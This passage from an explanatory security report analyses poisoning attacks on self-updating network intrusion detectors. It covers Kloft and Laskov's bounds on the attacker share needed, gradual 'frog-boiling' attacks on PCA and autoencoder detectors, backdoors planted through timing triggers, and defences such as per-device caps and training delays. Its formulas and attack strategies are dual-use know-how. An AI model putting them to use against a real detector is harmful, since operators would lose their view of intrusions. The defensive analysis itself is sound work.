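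The accepted point that moves the mean furthest towards A lies exactly on the boundary, on the straight line from c to A. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as

D = (c_i − c_0) · a / r,

where c_0 is the original mean, c_i is the mean after i new points, and a is a vector of length 1 pointing from c_0 to A. D is therefore the distance the mean has moved towards the attack, in radii. An attack three radii from the original mean becomes acceptable at D = 2, and one at 1.18 radii becomes acceptable at D = 0.18.

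### When the attacker supplies all the new data

Suppose first that the detector starts with n harmless points and never discards any. When it holds n + i points, one more point at distance r moves the mean by r / (n + i + 1). After i attack points, the total shift in radii is

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because the sum is never larger than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Turning it round gives the number of points the attacker needs:

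i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the shift in the mean because every accepted point, including the attacker's own, makes the mean harder to move. Nelson and Joseph showed this, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, also show that in their model an attacker needs more attack points when the detector is retrained less often. If the detector starts with no harmless data, and the attacker has T retrainings in which to shift the mean by D radii, the attack requires at least ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1) points. A shift of five radii takes at least 3,125 points over six retrainings, 199 over ten, and 55 even with unlimited retrainings.

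Keeping all data is seldom practical, however, because the detector then adapts to drift more and more slowly. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, therefore analysed a detector with a fixed window of n points. In the version that is easiest to calculate, each new point replaces an average one:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n.

Each attack point now moves the mean by r/n, however many came before it, so D = i/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000.

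| Shift needed, D | Attack points if the detector keeps all data | Attack points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all data helps greatly against distant attacks but hardly at all against one just outside the boundary.

A detector trained on "the last 30 days" discards its oldest points instead of average ones. This is worse for the defender, because the harmless points are discarded first while the attacker's remain. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent, and the attacker's progress is roughly linear under both, but it is faster when the oldest points are discarded. For the first n attack points, where n is the number of points in the training set, each one moves the mean by (D + 1)/n radii instead of 1/n, where D is the number of radii it has already moved. With n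 = 1,000, the mean has moved 1.72 radii after 1,000 attack points and reaches D = 2 after about 1,160, compared with 2,000 when average points are discarded.

Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that discards whichever old point most resembles the new one, which preserves variety in the training data and so might slow the attacker. With 100 training points and between 2 and 100 features, the attacker still made linear progress, and it became faster as the number of features grew. With many features, the rule was even less secure than replacing an average point.

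### When harmless traffic pulls the mean back

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Let ν be the attacker's share. On average, each new point then has two effects on the mean, both measured in units of r/n. The attacker pushes it towards the attack by ν, and harmless traffic, which still centres on the original mean, pulls it back by (1 − ν)D. The pull gets stronger as the mean moves, until the two are equal:

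ν = (1 − ν)D, so D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data the ceiling is 0.053 radii, with 20% it is 0.25, and with 50% it is a full radius. An attack that needs a shift of D therefore requires a share of at least

ν = D/(1 + D),

which is about 15% for D = 0.18 and 67% for D = 2. Kloft and Laskov's paper prints the condition for failure with the inequality reversed. The attack fails when the displacement it needs is greater than ν/(1 − ν), not smaller.

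They also calculate how quickly the mean approaches the ceiling. After i new points, harmless and malicious together, the expected shift is

(1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) × ν/(1 − ν).

The window length n affects only the speed of the shift. With a 30-day window and a 5% attacker share, the shift reaches 90% of its ceiling after about 73 days. A longer window gives the operator more time to notice, but an attacker with a large enough share can still succeed. The ceiling is the same if the detector discards its oldest points.

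The ceiling applies to the average outcome, but chance makes little difference when the window is large. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points, a 5% share and 500,000 new points, the measured shift closely followed the formula.

Harmless traffic limits the upload attack in the same way, but it may not stop the alarm limit from rising if that limit is proportional to the average. Suppose the attacker is active five days a week and the device uploads its usual 100 MB on the other two. The alarm limit levels off at about 207 MB with a fixed margin of 30 MB, and at about 490 MB if it is set at 1.3 times the average. If the attacker is active six days a week, the fixed-margin limit levels off at about 310 MB, but the proportional limit keeps rising and reaches 1,000 MB in about eight months.

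Tightening the radius raises the share the attacker needs. If the operator reduces r by 10%, an attack that was 1.18 times the old radius from the mean is now 1.31 times the new radius away. The required D rises from 0.18 to 0.31, and the smallest sufficient share rises from 15% to 24%. But the tighter radius also causes more false alarms on harmless traffic.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

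The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point. As the mean moves, some harmless points on the far side may fall outside the radius. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. If an attacker supplied 15% of the traffic and the detector rejected half of the harmless points, the attacker would supply 26% of the accepted data.

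Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop updating and restore an earlier safe state if the false positive rate exceeds a maximum, F. The expected shift is then at most

(ν + F(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − F)).

The formula comes from the same balance as before. At most a fraction F of the harmless points stop pulling, which reduces the pull to (1 − ν)(1 − F)D. The remaining harmless points may also lie slightly closer to the attack on average, which adds at most F(1 − ν) to the push. With F = 0, the result is ν/(1 − ν) again. When ν is 15%, the ceiling rises from 0.176 to 0.182 if F is 0.5%, and to 0.238 if F is 5%.

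If F is too low, updates stop almost permanently, and if it is too high, an attack gets through. Kloft and Laskov simulated poisoning with various attacker shares of the traffic against a detector that initially flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and concluded that 0.5% was a reasonable maximum for F. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate, and only then using it for an update.

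On the million-flow network, a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 false alarms a day, so an operator there would probably want a much lower maximum. Drift also triggers the stop. In the power-grid trial described earlier, a system update raised one device's false alarms 45-fold. Kloft and Laskov's rule would have frozen that device's baseline when it most needed to change.

### A test with twenty exploits

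Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on real web traffic. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany and drew a random sample of 2,950. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code) from Metasploit, a standard tool for testing defences. The detector represented each request by the three-byte strings it contained.

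For each exploit, they trained the detector on 1,000 harmless requests and set the radius so that it flagged 0.1% of such requests. They measured how far the exploit lay outside the boundary and calculated the critical share, which is the smallest share of traffic with which an attacker could make the detector accept the exploit. The nearest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the boundary and had a critical share of 5.5%. The farthest was 0.179 radii outside and had a critical share of 15.2%. Five of the 20 critical shares were below 10%, and the other 15 were between 13.2% and 15.2%.

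All these distances are small, so the exponential protection from keeping all data would have added little. In a separate experiment, the attacker had full control of the new data. The detector had 250 training requests, and each new request replaced the one most similar to it. The detector accepted the exploits after the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of the training data.

To check the critical shares, Kloft and Laskov simulated the whole process for two exploits. The farthest one, an attack on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, failed when the attacker supplied 5%, 10% or 14% of the data but succeeded at 16%. The predicted critical share was 15.2%. The nearest exploit failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, against a prediction of 5.5%, so the formula was accurate to within about a percentage point in both cases. The successful attack at 16% shows that a maximum false positive rate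 of 0.5% does not by itself prevent poisoning. That limit keeps the ceiling close to ν/(1 − ν), but an attacker with a large enough share of the data can still succeed.

There is no ceiling for a machine with its own baseline. In the earlier groups of ten and 50 machines, if the detector and distances were like those in the experiment, one compromised machine could get five of the 20 exploits accepted in the smaller group but none in the larger. To supply 15.2% of the larger group's data, it would have to send nearly nine times as much as each of the others, which the operator could detect by counting flows per machine.

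### Where the bounds stop applying

The fixed radius is probably the least realistic assumption. Kloft and Laskov justify it by saying that operators usually set the radius by hand after inspecting alarms, and they warn that attackers could also poison a radius learned from data. Yet resetting the threshold on recent traffic is the easiest way to adapt a detector. If an operator chooses the value that 0.1% of recent flows exceed, an attacker who supplies slightly more than 0.1% of the flows, all with high scores, can determine the new threshold. That is far less than the 5.5% needed to move the mean far enough for even the nearest exploit. The old threshold would flag many of these flows before the reset, but this helps only if someone examines the alarms or leaves the flagged flows out of the calculation.

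The analysis also assumes that harmless traffic stays centred on the original mean. If it drifts towards the attack by δ radii, the ceiling becomes δ + ν/(1 − ν). A drift of 0.1 radii would reduce the share the attacker needs to reach D = 0.18 from about 15% to 7.4%. Drift in another direction would not help the attacker in this way, but operators cannot choose the direction.

The amount of harmless traffic can vary even when its pattern doesn't drift, and this changes the attacker's share. Traffic on the Czech academic network fell by about a third in the summer holidays. An attacker who supplied 5% of the data before the holidays and kept sending the same amount would then supply 7.3%, which is above the critical share for three of the 20 exploits. Operators should therefore estimate ν for the quietest period that a training window might cover.

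Other assumptions overestimate the attacker, which favours the defender. Few attackers know the exact mean after every update, and the ideal attack point may not correspond to any real request. When Kloft and Laskov gave the attacker full control but required real byte strings, the attack progressed only about half as fast as the fixed-window formula predicts. The bound with a false-positive stop is less certain, because its proof requires harmless data to be spread symmetrically around the mean along the direction of the attack, and many traffic features, such as the number of bytes in a flow, are heavily skewed.

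The largest gap is that the formulas do not cover every type of detector. They extend to kernel methods, which measure distance after a nonlinear transformation and can therefore draw complicated boundaries. But an autoencoder has no single mean, and each update changes weights that affect the scores of many kinds of traffic, so nothing guarantees that one accepted flow moves the boundary by at most r/n. IDSMorph's centres look more like Kloft and Laskov's model, but IDSMorph updates them by a different rule, so the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) does not carry over either.

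More recent work has produced guarantees for a few other models. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that most proven defences assume an attacker who corrupts a dataset once, before training. Their method covers an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts each poisoned point to the model's current state. As in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, each new point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. The method calculates an upper bound on the average long-run damage that any such attacker could cause, without first finding the best attack.

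Bose and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the damage that poisoned data can do to an estimated mean and to linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They tested the classifier bounds on images, with attackers who supplied between 1% and 5% of the data. The damage from three types of attack always stayed below the bound.

Their version of the mean-estimation problem differs from Kloft and Laskov's in that the attacker's points must stay within a fixed distance r of the true mean, not of the current estimate. The expected shift is then at most νr, so even an attacker who supplies all the data can move the estimate by only r. In Kloft and Laskov's model such an attacker can move it without limit, because the accepted region moves with the estimate. A real operator does not know the true mean and would have to use an old, trusted estimate, which would become less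 accurate as the traffic drifted.

Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, so evidence of how much poisoning neural-network detectors can withstand comes mainly from experiments.

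## What poisoning experiments have found, and how realistic they are

In poisoning experiments, researchers play the attacker and try to change what a detector learns. In many of these experiments the researchers hid an attack, sometimes with very little poisoned data, but in most they had access or knowledge that an intruder would find hard to get.

### The boiling frog

Researchers often call slow poisoning "frog-boiling", after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms too gradually for it to notice. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues gave this name to an attack that they first presented at a conference in 2009 and described again in *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012). The attack targeted a network coordinate system rather than an intrusion detector. Such a system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map so that the distance between two positions predicts the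 delay between the computers. The file-sharing program Azureus, later called Vuze, used one.

Other researchers had tried to protect these coordinate systems by rejecting position reports that looked abnormal. Chan-Tin and colleagues defeated this protection with small, gradual changes and caused more disruption than earlier attacks. They concluded that rejecting outliers alone cannot secure a coordinate system.

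*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already used the same image in intrusion detection, describing "Boiling Frog" strategies against a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities.

### Extra traffic on the Abilene backbone

The experiment used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities. The network had 12 sites and 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the links into and out of each site. The detector received the average traffic volume on every link for each five-minute interval, or 2,016 measurements per link per week.

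It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. On a backbone, for example, traffic on nearly every link might rise in the morning and fall at night, so a single pattern could describe much of the change on all 54 links. The detector kept the four strongest patterns. For each new set of link volumes y, it found the closest volumes ŷ that these patterns could produce together, and scored what was left over:

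score = ‖y − ŷ‖²

A flood of traffic between two sites raises the volume on only some links. The four patterns reproduce this poorly, so the score is high.

Each week's detector learned its patterns from the previous week's traffic. The simulated attacker controlled one site and wanted to flood a route starting there without raising an alarm. During the training week, the attacker added irregular traffic along that route. PCA ranks patterns by how much variation they explain, so added traffic that fluctuates enough can tilt one of the four patterns towards the route. The detector then treats a surge there as ordinary variation. The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) does not apply to this attack, because the attacker changes which kinds of variation count as normal instead of moving an average.

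| Poisoning before the flood | Extra traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% |
| One week | 4% | about 8% |
| One week | 10% | 24% |
| Three weeks | 5% growth each week | about 50% |

Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%. An operator would have trouble spotting growth that slow, since summer holidays alone changed the traffic on the Czech academic network by about a third. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a related paper on the same kind of detector, reports that the slow strategy needs much less extra traffic and makes the attack only moderately longer.

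However, the attacker had considerable power, because a backbone site carries far more traffic than a single workstation. The result also covers only floods, which this detector detects by their volume. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more than four patterns did not protect the detector, and then developed a more robust version called ANTIDOTE.

### Autoencoders in a water plant

Like PCA, an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs its data, but it can learn more complicated patterns. Kravchik and several co-authors studied whether an attacker could poison autoencoders that detect attacks on industrial control systems, the computers and sensors that run plants. These detectors use process signals such as water levels and valve positions, not network traffic. Physical laws limit how these signals can vary together. For example, a tank cannot fill without an inflow. Network traffic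 has fewer such constraints, so the results are only indirect evidence about network detectors.

The simulated attacker controls one sensor and wants to report a false value without raising an alarm. It might report a low level in a full tank so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The attacker knows how the detector works and when it retrains. But the detector learns only from data that raised no alarm, so the false readings have to change gradually.

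In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that autoencoders resisted poisoning well. They tested ten attacks recorded at a small water-treatment plant that a Singapore university had built for research. Poisoning hid only four of them, and only after they had made the false readings less extreme. One of those four did not need poisoning, because its reduced version already scored below the alarm threshold. Adding two related signals to the model blocked three of the four, and halving the threshold blocked the other. The paper concludes that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

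A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported much more success with seven of the same ten attacks. One of its two methods moves the false readings from normal values towards the attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. The other uses the model's gradients to choose each step. The table shows how many of the seven attacks each method hid, depending on how many successive readings the detector examined together.

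| Readings examined together | Attacks hidden by direct steps | Attacks hidden using gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

The attacker never needed more than 39 poisoned sequences of readings, and often needed fewer than five.

The later paper did not test why the outcome changed, but its attacks were probably easier to hide. It left out three attacks on flow and pressure sensors, two of which had pushed readings outside the normal range by more than 22 times the width of that range. In 2020 the researchers had taken the false readings from recordings made during attacks. In 2021 they applied similar changes to recordings of normal operation, and no reading changed by more than the width of the normal range. Everything except the altered sensor therefore matched data the model had already learned. The model's output layer was also different.

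Adding signals to the model was a less reliable defence than it first seemed. In 2020, including a valve and a pump blocked two attacks on the first tank's level sensor. The 2021 model used the same four signals, but one or two poisoned sequences were enough to hide either attack when the detector examined two readings at a time.

Whether the attacks succeeded also depended on the alarm threshold. Most of the successes came with a threshold of 0.2, but Kravchik and colleagues found that on this plant's data it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. When they repeated three of the attacks with a threshold of 0.1, one failed whenever the detector examined ten or more readings together. Examining longer sequences lowered the F1 score for all the recorded attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

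They also ran two detectors in parallel on simulated signals and counted an alarm from either one as a detection. To hide an attack half as large as the signal's normal range, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the detector that examined 2 readings at a time, 5 against the one that examined 22, and 62 against both together.

Poisoning even one detector could require a lot of data. In another test on simulated signals, hiding an attack of the same size took 106 poisoned sequences, more than ten times the original training data. The researchers note that normal drift could undo such a long campaign, or a person could notice it.

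### Poisoning a plant that reacts

Unlike a recording, a working plant responds to false readings. If a sensor reports too much flow, a controller closes a valve, which changes other signals. Those changes can raise an alarm even if the false reading does not.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested their method on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They designed four attacks, each meant to force a shutdown, and first poisoned the detector with 4 to 11 sequences. Poisoning removed every alarm for three of the attacks. For the fourth, it cut the number of alarms from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came too close to the shutdown to give a useful warning.

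Preparing these attacks took far more work than altering a recording. Poisoning could itself shut the plant down too early, and the same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started. So the researchers trained one set of models to predict how the plant would react and another to predict shutdowns. The shutdown models alone used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. A real attacker would need an accurate simulation of the victim's plant to do the same.

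The researchers also tested what happens when the attacker's knowledge of the detector is slightly wrong. Using simulated signals, they prepared poison for a detector trained with one algorithm, then gave it to two detectors trained with different algorithms. The paper gives success rates of 40% and 28%, but these seem to count each original success twice. Its detailed results list 16 attacks that succeeded against the original detector, of which 13 also worked against the first of the other two and 9 against the second.

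Poison prepared for the autoencoder did not hide the attack from a convolutional network, a different type of neural network, in any of the 70 combinations tested. It still weakened the detector, reducing the attack's score by a similar amount. An attacker who knew the type of model in use might have succeeded, so operators have a reason to keep that information private.

Few other researchers have studied the problem directly. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a 2026 study of contaminated training data, notes that evasion of these detectors has received much more attention. It adds that experiments on continual updates do not fully show what happens when the first training data is already contaminated.

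### Chronic poisoning of classifiers

*BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested a slow attack, which it called chronic poisoning, on classifiers of network traffic. The attacker adds training examples that the current classifier accepts as normal but that lie close to its boundary with attacks. Each retraining moves the boundary a little further into the region of real attacks. The experiment ran for 15 rounds and limited the poison in each round to 7% of the training data.

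The table shows accuracy on three public datasets for logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary between the two classes, and for a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, before | After 15 rounds | Support vector machine, before | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 97.9% | 81.2% | 98.1% | 74.6% |
| NSL-KDD | 85.4% | 73.2% | 95.8% | 60.6% |
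| Kyoto 2006+ | 98.3% | 54.2% | 98.2% | 53.6% |

The 7% limit understates the attacker's share. In each round, the published procedure adds the attacker's examples to the training data but no new harmless traffic. If each round used its full allowance, the attacker would have supplied at least half of the examples labelled normal in the first two datasets by the end. This is closer to an attacker supplying all the new data than to an intruder on one machine among hundreds. The datasets are also old. The Kyoto traffic used in this test dates from 2009, and the other two datasets are older.

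### Backdoors in recent network detectors

Experiments from 2026 are more relevant to current network detectors. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tests a transformer, a type of neural network that can interpret each property of a flow in light of the others. To limit forgetting, the detector uses replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier traffic into each update. The researchers divided the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset into four successive stages. After the last stage, accuracy was above 99.8% with replay, whether or not harmless traffic reappeared at every stage, but had fallen to 0.5% without replay.

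The researchers then attacked the stored examples in two ways. When they changed the labels, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as the detector that had no stored examples. The corrupted examples had apparently stopped protecting the model from forgetting. Any operator would notice a drop this large and could restore an earlier version.

Their other attack was a backdoor, which teaches a model to accept anything that contains a particular trigger while still classifying other data correctly. The trigger was a pattern in packet timing. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector misclassified 95% to 100% of the flows containing the trigger.

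How easily analysts would notice this backdoor depends on the kind of errors behind the 97% accuracy. If the drop of about 2.5 percentage points came entirely from new false alarms, analysts on the million-flow network would receive about 25,000 more alarms a day and would quickly investigate. If it came entirely from missed attacks, the number of alarms would hardly change.

The experiment used storage budgets of 1% to 10%. These figures appear to describe how many examples the detector kept, not what fraction of them the attacker changed, so they are not comparable with the attacker's share ν. To change the stored labels, an attacker would also need access to the defender's systems, which is much more than the ability to send traffic. Planting a backdoor might be easier, since a detector that labels some of its own training data could label the attacker's flows harmless and store them.

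In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, and the models still performed almost normally on clean traffic. On the million-flow network, that share would be ten flows a day. By comparison, the lowest critical share that Kloft and Laskov calculated was 5.5%.

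The two figures differ so much partly because the attacks do different things. To shift a mean, the attacker has to outweigh the harmless traffic that pulls it back. A backdoor leaves most of the boundary where it was and adds an exception for a rare pattern, which a neural network with many weights can learn from a few examples. Harmless traffic rarely contains that pattern, so little of it contradicts the exception. A low share of attacker traffic in the training data therefore protects a neural network much less than it protects a detector based on an average.

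### What access these attacks would require

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, provide a way to judge how realistic such experiments are. They assume that the attacker already controls at least one machine on the network, and then examine five kinds of power:

- access to the training data, either to read it or to change it
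- knowledge of the features that the detector computes
- knowledge of the trained model itself
- the ability to submit traffic and see how the detector classifies it
- the ability to alter real traffic, or only the features computed from it

They consider it realistic for an attacker to know some of the features, because most detectors use similar ones and an expert can guess many of them. An attacker is unlikely to know the model in detail, since it is on one of the best-protected machines in the organisation. An intruder who could take over that machine would also have simpler ways to avoid detection than poisoning.

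By this standard, most of the experiments assume a powerful attacker.

| Experiment | What the attacker can do | What the attacker knows | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Add traffic from a backbone site | Traffic volume at that site | 10% extra for a week, or 5% growth a week |
| Kloft and Laskov | Add web requests | The detector and its current state | 5.5% to 15.2% of new data |
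| Li and colleagues | Add examples at each retraining | The training data and the detector's decisions | Up to 7% per round for 15 rounds |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Falsify one sensor | The detector and its retraining schedule | 1 to 39 sequences in the water plant |

Kravchik and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. Volt Typhoon has broken into infrastructure networks, but the advisory about the group contains no sign that it obtained a detector's model. The assumption is useful for finding a worst case but is little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed in practice.

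Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed attacks on learned network detectors published up to March 2021. Only 4 of the 39 attack scenarios they list involve poisoning. All four changed the computed features instead of real traffic, and none checked whether the altered examples kept the properties of the originals. Because features depend on each other, a real sender may be unable to make every change an experiment can, such as raising the number of bytes in a flow without changing the number of packets. When Kloft and Laskov required real byte strings, poisoning slowed by about half.

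### Retraining as a way into the training data

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that periodic retraining gives an attacker indirect access to the training data. But they consider poisoning the data this way unfeasible unless the attacker can also read it, since otherwise the attacker cannot be sure that the detector has been trained on the poisoned data.

That seems too strict for a detector that updates itself from all the traffic it accepts. Uncertainty makes poisoning such a detector slower and riskier, but still possible. In the earlier example of a device whose uploads grow a little every day, the attacker only has to keep each day's total below the alarm limit, without confirming each update. An attacker who does not know the limit can be cautious and stay well below it. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule can space the poison further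 apart.

An attacker who cannot query the detector is most uncertain just before the real attack, when they have to guess whether the poisoning has moved the baseline far enough. If it hasn't, the attack raises the alarm that the poisoning was meant to prevent. Testing the detector with smaller attacks first could also raise alarms. Systems that automatically block suspicious traffic give the attacker more information, because a blocked connection shows that the detector flagged it.

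An attacker could buy the same commercial product and test it in private, but this is less useful when the detector learns a local baseline, because the purchased copy has not learned from the victim's traffic and its limits will differ from those of the victim's detector. An intruder could try to train the copy on traffic recorded inside the victim's network. From one compromised workstation, an intruder can usually record only a small part of that traffic, but from a central server they could record much more.

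For most organisations, the more plausible danger is therefore a patient intruder who controls one or two machines and knows roughly what the detector measures. Such an intruder has little influence on a network-wide average but may supply most of the data for a single machine or a rarely used service, where poisoning also requires much less knowledge. The backdoor results justify caution with neural networks even when the attacker supplies only a small share of the training data, but those attacks depend on the right examples entering training labelled "harmless".

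### The lack of known cases

None of these studies reports that a real attacker poisoned an intrusion detector in use. For comparison, Apruzzese and colleagues describe a real-world case in which researchers evaded the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers could not influence the filter's training, but because the model was part of the browser, they could test as many web pages as they liked against it. They disguised a malicious page until its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

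The lack of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning does not happen, because a successful attack would leave little to find. The detector would raise no alarm, and the gradual change in its baseline would look like ordinary drift. If investigators later discovered the intrusion, they would know that the detector missed it but not why. To find out, they would need the earlier versions of the model and the data from each update, which many organisations may not keep.

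A missed attack is also poor evidence of poisoning, since detectors miss some attacks anyway. Suppose that attackers have poisoned the detectors on 1% of networks, and that poisoning raises the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%, as it did on Abilene. The probability that a missed attack came from a poisoned network, if all networks face equal numbers of attacks, is then

0.01 × 0.24 / (0.01 × 0.24 + 0.99 × 0.04) ≈ 6%.

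Investigators would be right to suspect an ordinary failure first, so real poisoning could easily go unrecognised.

The closest real-world evidence comes from spam filters. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They reported large numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from these reports.

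Spammers have advantages that an intruder lacks. They can open many accounts to submit false reports, and they can check whether their own messages reach the inbox. One successful attempt could help them reach a huge number of people, whereas an intruder who poisons a local baseline gains access to only one organisation. The Gmail attempts show that criminals will try to corrupt a model's training data when it takes little effort, but they do not show how often anyone would make the greater effort needed against an intrusion detector.

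## Limiting what each update can teach the detector

Because poisoning is hard to recognise afterwards, operators need to limit how much an update can change the detector. They can restrict the data used for training, choose a model that a few strange examples cannot distort, or check how much the updated detector differs from an earlier one.

### Capping what one device can contribute

A source cap limits how much of the training data any one device can supply. Suppose 2,000 devices produce the million daily flows in the earlier examples, and an attacker controls 20 of them. Those 20 send 15% of the flows, or 7,500 each, while the others send about 429 each. If engineers weight the flows so that every device counts equally in training, the attacker's share falls from 15% to 20 / 2,000, or 1%.

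For a detector based on an average, cutting the attacker's share from 15% to 1% lowers the maximum shift from 0.176 radii to 0.010, according to Kloft and Laskov's formula. A 15% share was enough to get at least five of their 20 exploits accepted, but 1% is too little for any of them. The attacker would have to control 300 devices to regain a 15% share.

The result depends on what the cap counts:

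| Situation | Attacker's share | Ceiling on the shift |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 15% | 0.18 radii |
| Equal share for each of the 2,000 devices | 1% | 0.01 radii |
| Same cap, but each compromised device poses as ten | 9.2% | 0.10 radii |
| Same cap in a group of 50 that includes all 20 | 40% | 0.67 radii |
| Baseline for one compromised device | 100% | none |

An attacker who can invent new addresses can regain much of the influence the cap removes, so the cap should apply to something harder to fake, such as registered devices or physical network ports. The cap cannot protect a baseline kept for a single device, because that device supplies all the data. Discarding half of the device's flows would not help, since an attacker who controls it also produces the rest.

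A cap also causes false alarms on busy machines because it can leave rare but legitimate activity out of the training data. If engineers sample 429 flows a day from each device, they discard more than 99% of the flows from a file server that sends 100,000. An activity that accounts for one in a thousand of the server's flows would be missing from about two-thirds of the daily samples. Putting servers in their own group avoids this, but an attacker's share of the training data is larger in a small group.

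The cap should cover the data that sets the alarm threshold as well as the data for the baseline. *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, a blog post by the Finnish security company F-Secure, describes a shared model of which programs normally start which others. One participating customer could lower all of its alarm thresholds by adding records of rare events unrelated to the planned attack.

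Capping each source's share of the training data does little against backdoors. If every device contributes equally, each supplies 0.05% of the data, which is 50 times the 0.001% that Spelter and colleagues needed to implant a backdoor. Their most effective triggers used packet timing, while triggers based on packets per second needed considerably more poisoned data.

### Delaying the use of new data

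Holding new data back for some weeks gives investigators time to find an intruder before the detector learns from the intruder's traffic. If they have a 3% chance of discovering an intrusion each day, a 30-day delay lets them find about 60% of intrusions in time to delete the affected data.

The delay also applies to harmless changes. A new service that causes 900 false alarms a day would cause 27,000 in the 30 days before the detector could begin to learn it. Operators can release the service's traffic for training early once its owner has confirmed the change.

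*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) provides a theoretical basis for such delays. Most defences assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can poison. Wang and Feizi instead limit how long ago the poisoning began (earliness) and how long it lasted. They assume that the attacker cannot backdate data, which is reasonable for flow records unless the intruder controls the sensor. A detector trained without the latest 30 days of data is therefore immune to any poisoning that began within them, however many flows the attacker added. A delay can stop a recent backdoor that a source cap would let through.

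Their own method uses recent data but limits its influence. At the end of each period, engineers train a new model on only the latest n periods, and the latest k models vote on each new item. Poisoning that lasted τ periods can affect at most

τ + n − 1

of those models. With monthly models, n = 1 and k = 12, an attack that lasted up to five months could not overturn a unanimous vote. However, a harmless new service would also have to wait until seven of the 12 models had learned it, so it could cause false alarms for about seven months. Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines, which a model had to sort by topic, so its cost on a real network is unknown.

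Neither approach stops an intruder who stays long enough. Volt Typhoon had access to some networks for at least five years, far longer than any practical delay. The defence in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) has a similar limit. It guarantees that learning converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. If each update counts as a task, an intruder who poisons every tenth update falls outside the guarantee.

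Stored examples can also outlast the attack. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* points out that a detector relies on its replay store at every future update, so one corrupted example can keep doing damage. Operators should record the date and source of each stored example so that they can delete all examples from a compromised device once they discover the intrusion.

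### Filtering outliers before training

Another defence is to remove training examples that look unlike the rest. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, tested this with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples. Their detector examined system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, so the results are only indirect evidence about network traffic.

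The researchers added attack examples to the training data, equal to 5% to 20% of the number of harmless ones. Adding the attacks furthest outside the boundary did the most damage. With less than 10% poison, this could reduce accuracy to 0.5, which is no better than guessing because half of the test examples were attacks.

Their filter uses DBSCAN, a method that finds clusters by looking for places where examples lie close together. It works in four steps:

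1. Count how many other examples lie within a distance ε of each example. The researchers used ε = 0.3, after converting the system calls to frequencies.
2. Mark an example as a core point if it has at least 100 such neighbours.
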